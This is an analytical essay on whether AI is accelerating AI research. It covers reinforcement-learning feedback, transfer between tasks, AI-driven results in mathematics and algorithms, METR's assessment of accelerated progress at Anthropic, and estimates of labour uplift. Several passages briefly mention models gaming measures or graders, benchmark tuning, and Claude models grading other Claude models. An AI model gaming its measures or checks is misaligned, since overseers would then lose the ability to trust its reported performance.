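Testing a program may take seconds, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks. Suppose that a model needs a thousand rounds of practice and that each round has to wait for the results of the last. Training would last about six weeks if each round took an hour, but 38 years if each took two weeks. A laboratory could run many experiments in parallel within each round, but it would still have to wait for their results before starting the next round.

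Markets and courts also give feedback slowly, and that feedback is noisy. A good business plan can fail because of a recession, so a model would need many examples to learn which plans are good. In the Transformer article, sceptics point to self-driving cars, which also learn partly in simulation but have taken decades to develop because developers have to test each version safely on real roads.

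Chan and colleagues note that ideas in AI research can be tested relatively quickly, because agents can change a program, run it and see whether the result improves. This makes a feedback loop in AI research possible even if progress in biology remains slow. But some parts of research are much harder to check. Forethought points out that developers have plenty of data on code but far less on research taste, the ability to choose questions worth months of work.

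For such tasks, companies can ask experts to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a model grade attempts against it. They are also experimenting with models trained specifically to check answers. These approaches let models practice on many more kinds of task, but they bring back the problem of biased checks.

### Does the skill carry over?

The evidence so far suggests that training on mathematics and code also makes models somewhat better at other tasks, but not enough for that training to be sufficient on its own.

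In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that had become better at mathematics and found that most had improved little in other areas. When the researchers trained one model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved or improved its other abilities, while copying worked solutions often damaged them. This suggests that practice transfers better than imitation. The tianpan.co post describes a system called SPIRAL, in which four models practised competitive games against themselves and improved by an average of 10% on eight tests of reasoning. A computer could check the answers to those tests, so the result doesn't show that the models got better at matters of judgement.

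People in the industry are fairly pessimistic about how well training on one kind of task transfers to others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and Forethought describes generalization from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited. Companies' spending supports this view, since they pay for models to practice filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. They would have little need for this practice if solving contest problems taught models to do office work.

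Forethought thinks that weak transfer may matter less in the long run, because a learning algorithm can transfer even if a trained network doesn't. AlphaZero's chess network couldn't play Go, but the same algorithm learned both games from scratch. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as people do, it could learn each new job from a modest number of examples. Forethought suggests that a thousand workers per occupation could record enough experience in four months. This is plausible, but nobody has found such an algorithm, and AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and an exact score for every game it learned.

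### The people who still write the tasks

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Together, the leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to the Transformer article. Barber and Denain found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost $300,000.

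These sums are small next to computing costs. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Mechanize, one supplier, estimates that a company uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. If AI wrote the tasks for free, the total cost of buying a task and training on it would fall by 8% for a $200 task and by 45% for a $2,000 task.

Speed would probably be the greater benefit, because good tasks are scarce at any price. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, including making sure they don't hand the job to a chatbot. In some fields, experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists is limited. AI that could write and check tasks as well as these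 experts would remove a bottleneck, and its output could go into training almost immediately.

### Beyond the best human examples

Hiring experts to improve training data also stops working once models are better than the experts. Until then, companies can improve their data by filtering it or paying for better demonstrations. Beyond that point, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forecasts that extend the past trend in software efficiency may therefore depend on improvements in data that will become harder to make.

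New ideas create a similar difficulty. Today's models can work with the Transformer architecture partly because people have written so many tutorials and discussions about it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and AI would have to generate it or learn from far fewer examples.

Forethought expects both problems to slow a software intelligence explosion but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It argues that they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling of efficiency took 50% longer, the ten doublings that take 20 months with *r* = 1.5 would take 30, but each would still be faster than the last. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the delays would be longer. He said much of what AI needs to learn is in people's heads or depends on studies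 nobody has done, and developers would need several attempts to learn how to use each new kind of data.

Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. At *r* = 1.5, a handicap that grew by about 26% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. The handicap could grow if the work of more capable models became steadily harder to check. That is less likely for programs, which a computer can run and test, than for research plans whose value takes years to become clear.

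## Breakthroughs in mathematics and algorithms

A mathematical proof is even easier to check than a program, because software such as Lean can confirm every step once the proof is in a formal language. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. In early 2026 it was proving minor conjectures. In May a model from OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, said he would have recommended the paper on the disproof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". By the autumn AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

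Such results could bring AGI closer in two ways. Some are algorithms, which could make AI cheaper to train and run. AI's success in mathematics may also mean it will soon be equally good at AI research.

### Fewer multiplications

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, so a better way to multiply matrices seems the most direct way for mathematics to speed up AI. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, though it requires more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the grid and again on the blocks takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

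The record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices stayed at 49 multiplications until 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program that treated the search for such methods as a game, found a method with 47. It works only in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which neural networks don't use. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that needed complex numbers, but mathematicians have since adapted it to ordinary numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues cut the number of other operations it needs from 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026).

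| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's, used twice (improved version) | 49 | 156 | 205 |
| AlphaEvolve's, as improved by Dumas and colleagues | 48 | 204 | 252 |

For matrices of single numbers, the method with the fewest multiplications uses the most operations in total. It can reduce the total when each entry is itself a large block, because multiplying two blocks with *b* rows takes about 2*b*<sup>3</sup> operations, while adding them takes only *b*<sup>2</sup>. Going from 49 block multiplications to 48 requires 48 more block additions, so it reduces the total only if *b* is above 24. Even with enormous blocks, it saves at most 1/49 of the operations, or about 2%.

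A program can also use the method again inside each block, and so on down to single numbers. Each level increases the saving, but also the work spent on extra additions. By Dumas and colleagues' formulas, AlphaEvolve's method takes less work than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows, which would each fill over a petabyte of memory. If both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, the crossover falls to about 4,500 rows. Matrices of that size are realistic for a language model, but even at 16,000 rows the saving is only about 2%.

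The extra additions take more time on chips than these counts imply. Nvidia's H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in its matrix units. Adding two such numbers and storing the result moves six bytes, and the chip's main memory moves about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough for some 560 billion additions. An addition that goes through main memory therefore takes as long as nearly 1,800 operations in the matrix units. Engineers can avoid some of these memory transfers, but the extra additions and subtractions also introduce rounding errors, which is a problem when developers are moving to less and less precise numbers.

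DeepMind got a practical speed-up in 2022 by having AlphaTensor search for methods that ran fast on a particular chip. On two chips of the time, the methods it found multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual ones. If a gain of that size applied to an entire training run today, it would equal two to four weeks of progress at tenfold growth a year. AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini kernel, by contrast, does as many multiplications as before.

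### Better bounds and faster programs

Theorists care less about 4 × 4 matrices than about how the number of operations grows with matrix size. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *Kn*<sup>ω</sup> operations, where *K* is a constant and ω depends on the method. The exponent ω is 3 for the ordinary method and about 2.81 for Strassen's, and by 2024 researchers had proved that 2.3713 was possible. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. In November it released a partly machine-checked proof that 9/4 is the exact limit for every number system. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof, if it holds, refutes an old conjecture that the number of operations can be reduced almost to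 *n*<sup>2</sup>, the number of entries in a matrix.

The exponent leaves out *K*, which is so large for the earlier record methods that nobody uses them. On matrices with 10,000 rows, a method with exponent 2.25 does less work than the ordinary one only if *K* is below 2,000. With a *K* of 200, it would do a tenth of the work, so reducing *K* is worth pursuing. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) already gives a concrete version of the method. Researchers would still have to solve the problems with memory and rounding.

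The results on 3-SAT show how far a bound on running time can be from a useful program. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the choices takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The exponential time hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which produced 14 million tokens with no human input.

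Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains OpenAI's version in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a less important factor, its running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for every *c*. But it shrinks so slowly that for a million variables it is still about 0.97, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the *O*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that the version with this running time tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

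Engineers do solve large problems of this kind, for instance when they verify chip designs. Their programs exploit patterns in real problems and are far faster than exhaustive search, so they have no practical use for the new algorithm. Fortnow adds that it doesn't speed up the best methods for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

The refutation does remove some supposed barriers. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues showed in 2022 that if a stronger form of the hypothesis is true, computing a Transformer's attention takes time roughly quadratic in the length of the text. The refutation also disproves that stronger form, so their proof no longer rules out a much faster exact method. But as Fortnow points out, a claim that relied on the hypothesis may still be true. Developers who want faster attention already use approximations such as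 linear attention, which the proof never ruled out.

Linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities, is closer to everyday use. In November OpenAI released an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints and doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the field's two biggest open problems. But existing software solves most real linear programs quickly, and developers train neural networks by other methods, so even a much faster solver would mainly help AI companies with side jobs such as scheduling.

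A theoretical advance in linear programming has led to better software before. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but his method was too slow in practice. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a different polynomial-time method that worked well, and methods descended from it are now standard. AI might shorten the time between a theoretical result and a practical algorithm, but the practical algorithm would again be a separate discovery.

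### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) sees these results mainly as a sign of what AI will soon do in AI research. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved the Millennium problem in 88 hours. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

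Patel accepts that AI has done best at problems with a clear goal and a checkable answer. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding and new concepts, not just settled conjectures. AI companies, however, will adopt any method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Patel therefore thinks great persistence, combined with knowledge of many neighbouring fields, is worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

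Patel's main example is the Transformer. He reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and pass information across long texts. The dates mostly support this. Attention for translation appeared in 2014, but two other important parts came later: residual connections, which let signals skip layers, in December 2015, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals in a stable range, in July 2016. The Transformer appeared in June 2017. An automated researcher in mid-2015 would have had to invent those parts or find substitutes. One in mid-2016 would have had nearly everything, so a saving of one year seems easier to defend than a saving of two.

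An automated researcher might have recognized the Transformer's advantage in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer performed much better than the older recurrent design even at their smallest scale. But the automated researcher would first have had to try a network without recurrent cells, which Zoph and Le's search could not do. Inventing the Transformer mostly meant connecting known ideas, but it also required asking whether recurrence was necessary.

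### Choosing the question

Three months before Patel's essay, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that choosing questions is a separate skill from proving theorems. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but didn't choose which to prove, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without going through the unimportant ones. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do the same, and there is no good benchmark or verifiable reward for training it to. He also thinks the greatest advances in mathematics were new fields, such as probability theory, which let people ask kinds of questions they could not state before.

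*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, another essay from August 2026, likewise sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. That is a good reply if AI researchers already know which questions to ask, and to some extent they do, because "how can we reach this loss with less compute?" has been a productive question for a decade.

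Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that developers already have good measures, such as loss on text that the model has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good learning methods tend to spread, as the Transformer did from translation to images. His answer is reasonable for pretraining. But a design can predict text better and still do worse at other tasks, as Liu and colleagues found, and there is no agreed measure of research taste or good judgement.

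Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between the two. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier to run. Good ideas would then matter more than good execution, but he doesn't expect faster engineering to make models very different in kind.

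### Experiments are expensive and noisy

Mathematical research needs very little compute per idea. If Anthropic's model used a trillion parameters for each token (the true figure isn't public), writing the 14 million tokens behind its 3-SAT algorithm took about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Training CFDN once at its larger size took about 25 times as much, and the largest training runs take over three million times as much. The estimate for the algorithm may be a little low, because the 14 million tokens may not include failed attempts. Still, a company can try another proof just by running the model for longer, but it has to train a large model to find out whether an architecture works at full scale.

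To compare progress in data with progress in architectures since 2019, Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than new architectures did, mainly because of better filtering and synthetic data. Patel takes this as good news for automation, because machine-learning researchers can do such work without being experts in anything else. The finding also means that much of the progress came from work that researchers can test only by training models.

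Repeating experiments can greatly reduce the problem of noise. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 10 really help. If a test catches 80% of the good changes and wrongly passes 5% of the others, the agent gets 8 real improvements and about 50 false ones, so most of the changes that pass do so by chance. Repeating the test on those 58 leaves about 6 real improvements and 2 or 3 false ones, and requires only 6% more experiments. Lean rejects invalid proofs immediately, and repetition filters out false improvements nearly as well. But repetition can't show whether a change that works in small models will also work in large ones.

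### Has discovery sped up?

If AI were already as useful for improving algorithms as for finding proofs, public records should show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) checked every public series of discoveries they could find for a change in pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the two researchers audited it.

The change was sharpest in cybersecurity. The table shows the number of security flaws disclosed in four cases, with part-year figures for 2026 converted to an annual rate.

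| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to the date given | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws marked as AI-found or AI-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 69% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

Many of the new flaws were minor, including 22 of the 36 in cURL. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded a 10% rise in the number of flaws that attackers had used, compared with 45% for all disclosed flaws. However, attacks can come long after a disclosure.

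Mathematics had probably sped up too, but Cunningham and Rush found this harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics on a major preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure their quality. AI had helped solve three problems from five established lists of open problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed.

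Seven series on algorithms and optimization showed no clear acceleration. AI systems had made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun and cut about 23% from the record time for training a small image classifier, but neither gain was unusual compared with earlier years. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and a language model was credited with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The commercial solver Gurobi became about 1.4 times as fast over four yearly releases up to 2025, with none of the improvement credited to AI.

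The seventh series was the matrix multiplication exponent. People lowered it by 0.004 from 1990 to 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI used AI to lower it by another 0.121, about 29 times as much. But this result is a theorem, whereas the other six series measure what working programs achieve. The public evidence therefore shows AI speeding up progress on proofs much more than progress on programs.

Cunningham and Rush find the result for algorithms puzzling, because a team led by Yuksekgonul had reported in January that a simple, cheap system beat the best known result on all five optimization problems it tried. They suggest that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms, that some fields may be harder for language models, or that the data may be poor. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy can't explain why Stockfish's progress didn't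 speed up, since anyone can contribute to it, but it could hide a great deal of progress in AI training. METR's later work inside Anthropic found that progress on well-scoped tasks had sped up.

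## AI agents doing research inside AI companies

If AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has to come from inside those companies. The most detailed such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

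### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news summary of METR's assessment, reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR called this access unprecedented, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

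Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they bear directly on whether software is improving faster, whereas benchmark scores mix the effects of software and compute. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

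METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. None of this gives much reason to think METR exaggerated the speed-up, and according to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected to find a substantial one.

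### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track two years of AI progress. The models of 2024 fail almost all of a test that is hard today, and today's models pass almost all of a test that was hard in 2024. METR therefore relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

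$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

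METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

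The interval reflects noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also used the redacted evidence to reach its overall judgement of about twice the old rate, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani add that the team had some internal disagreements.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which casts more doubt on the headline figure than any other result. Adding these models changes the estimated difficulty of the tests, and therefore how much Anthropic's models appear to have improved. METR offers two explanations for the gap.

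One explanation is that the Anthropic-only figures understate how fast the company was improving before October 2025, which makes the later pace look more exceptional than it was. If so, 1.4 is closer to the truth. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' high scores would then make well-known tests look easier than they are, and Anthropic's gains on them would be underestimated, so 1.9 would be the better figure. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a reader who can't see the redacted evidence has about as much reason to believe 1.4 as 1.9.

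The index also becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. On the curve above, a rise from 95% to 98% counts as much as one from 50% to 72%. Many benchmarks contain a few faulty questions, so a small change near the top may be due more to those questions than to the model's ability. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks as one reason for uncertainty. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

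Finally, the result applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on these tasks but more slowly on the messier work that AGI would also have to do.

### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would move at about 1.18 times its old pace. If it now moves at only 1.4 times its old pace, AI would supply 0.32 of the extra 0.4. On METR's figures, then, AI adds between about a third and three-quarters of Anthropic's former rate of progress.

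METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is less sure about other causes, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, responded to METR's assessment with a good rival explanation. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited the OpenAI acceleration to coding agents, which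 were not good enough then.

Epoch AI independently found strong evidence of the earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability and concluded that reasoning models seemed to be responsible.

This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 quite well. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast through 2026. A new training method could raise the pace once and keep it there, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. But AI assistance could produce the same steady pace if research was getting harder while the assistants were getting better. METR gave reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted them. Another rise in Anthropic's pace without a new training method would be much stronger evidence for METR's view.

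One model also strongly influences the trend. In the spring, Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was about one point above the line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may have been unusually large, in which case later models could fall back towards the trend. Anthropic credited the jump to human research.

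METR rejects a single jump as the full explanation, because scores kept rising quickly on later, unreleased models. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. A lasting change in the growth rate matters more for the feedback loop than a one-off jump, so 1.63 may be a fairer figure than 1.9 for the part of the acceleration that could continue.

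### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling progress would at first have taken a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, and may now take about 10 times. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

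Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. An uplift of ten is equivalent to fitting ten days of thinking, reading, meetings and programming into one. This helps far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because it avoids the loss of efficiency that comes from having more people work in parallel.

Cotra starts from the fact that researchers can speed up only the software part of progress. Growth in training compute supplies the rest, and the calculation assumes that this growth has not changed. If software accounted for a share *s* of past progress, then doubling the total requires software to improve

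$$\frac{1+s}{s}$$

times as fast as before. The result is 2.5 if software accounted for two-thirds of progress and 3 if it accounted for half. Ho's estimates of tenfold annual growth in software efficiency and fivefold growth in compute imply a share of about 59%, which gives 2.7. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

This step also assumes that each extra point on Anthropic's index requires the same percentage increase in effective compute. If reasoning training made the same effective compute yield more points on well-specified tasks, researchers would need less help from AI to produce the observed scores.

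The next step is from software to labour. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour *L* and experiment compute *K* both matter:

$$\text{speed of software progress} \propto L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

With equal weights, *a* is one-half. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in speed. Doubling the speed therefore takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

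The equal weights are a guess, and the answer depends heavily on them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does the same calculation with a weight of 0.55 on labour and attributes two-thirds of past progress to software. With these numbers, doubling progress requires an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood Research considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies weights in this range to METR's estimates, again attributing two-thirds of past progress to software.

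| Overall progress, compared with before | Uplift if labour's weight is 0.7 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.9 times | 3.4 | 5.5 | 17 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |

These figures hold only if AI caused all of the acceleration. If it caused only 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, the uplift with equal weights would be 4.3 instead of 5.5.

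Under the formula, extra labour can also make up for missing compute without limit. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, even an enormous labour uplift might not double progress, and the doubling would need another explanation. But AI can reduce the compute each experiment needs by writing faster code. This works like extra experiment compute, so it would reduce the labour uplift needed.

Cotra's figure for today is higher because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human staff keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

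This effect could be larger than Cotra's move from 4–9 to 10 suggests. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling research effort each year has tripled algorithmic efficiency each year. If efficiency now improves 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow about 16-fold a year to sustain that pace. The old sources of growth still supply a factor of three, and AI has to supply the rest through labour, which has only half the weight in research effort. The necessary uplift would then more than double every three months, from 6 to about 14 after one quarter and over 30 after two. I find it hard to believe that the actual uplift has risen that quickly. More likely, ideas have not become harder to find at the old rate, or some of the acceleration came from something other than AI.

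Nobody has published a direct measurement of uplift to compare with these numbers. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold uplift with the company's internal models, and notes that this is surprisingly close to 10.

The uplift in those reports is also far below what Anthropic once thought was needed to double overall progress. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff survey had put that uplift at 4, which suggested that about 40 was needed. Redwood Research objected at the time that 40 would much more than double progress, and that about 5 would be enough. If METR's assessment and the staff's current reports are both roughly right, Redwood Research was closer.

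### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic has published much more data about its engineers' use of AI than about its algorithms. The table gives its main figures from the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote (May) | Over 80% | How much of the code matters to research |
| Code merged per engineer per day (second quarter) | 8 times the 2024 level | Whether a new line is worth as much as an old one |
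| Employees' estimates of their output with Mythos Preview (March) | Median of about 4 times | Whether employees can judge this |
| Success of Claude Code on the most open-ended tasks (May) | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Another Claude did the judging |
| Cases in which Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher had taken (April) | 64% of 129 | Anthropic picked cases in which the researcher had gone off course |

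AI can write a large share of a company's code while speeding up the work only a little. If an engineer spends a fifth of the week typing code and Claude takes over all of it, Claude writes 100% of the code, but the engineer's output rises by at most 25%. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before February 2025. The rise since then reflects how quickly the company's working habits changed, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research became.

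The eightfold rise in code is more informative, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a post on METR's site, Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as before, and concludes from this rise that coding agents alone have given Anthropic's researchers a more than twofold uplift. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

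The disagreement is about how much coding contributes to a researcher's output and how much of the extra code is useful, as a rough calculation shows. If coding has a weight of one-third, in the same kind of formula that Cotra uses, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. With a weight of one-half, output rises 2.8-fold. But AI often writes longer programs than people do, and if the eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in useful code, the two increases fall to 1.6-fold and 2-fold.

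AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of labour, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long.

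The feedback loop depends more on how far Claude can do research without a person choosing what to try. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

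Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These scores are better evidence of improvement between models than of how Claude's judgement compares with a researcher's, because the models were tested on the same cases and in every case the researcher's choice had room for improvement.

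Anthropic says large gaps remain in AI's ability to choose goals, a skill Ord thinks it lacks in mathematics. METR, which had inside access, similarly reports that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

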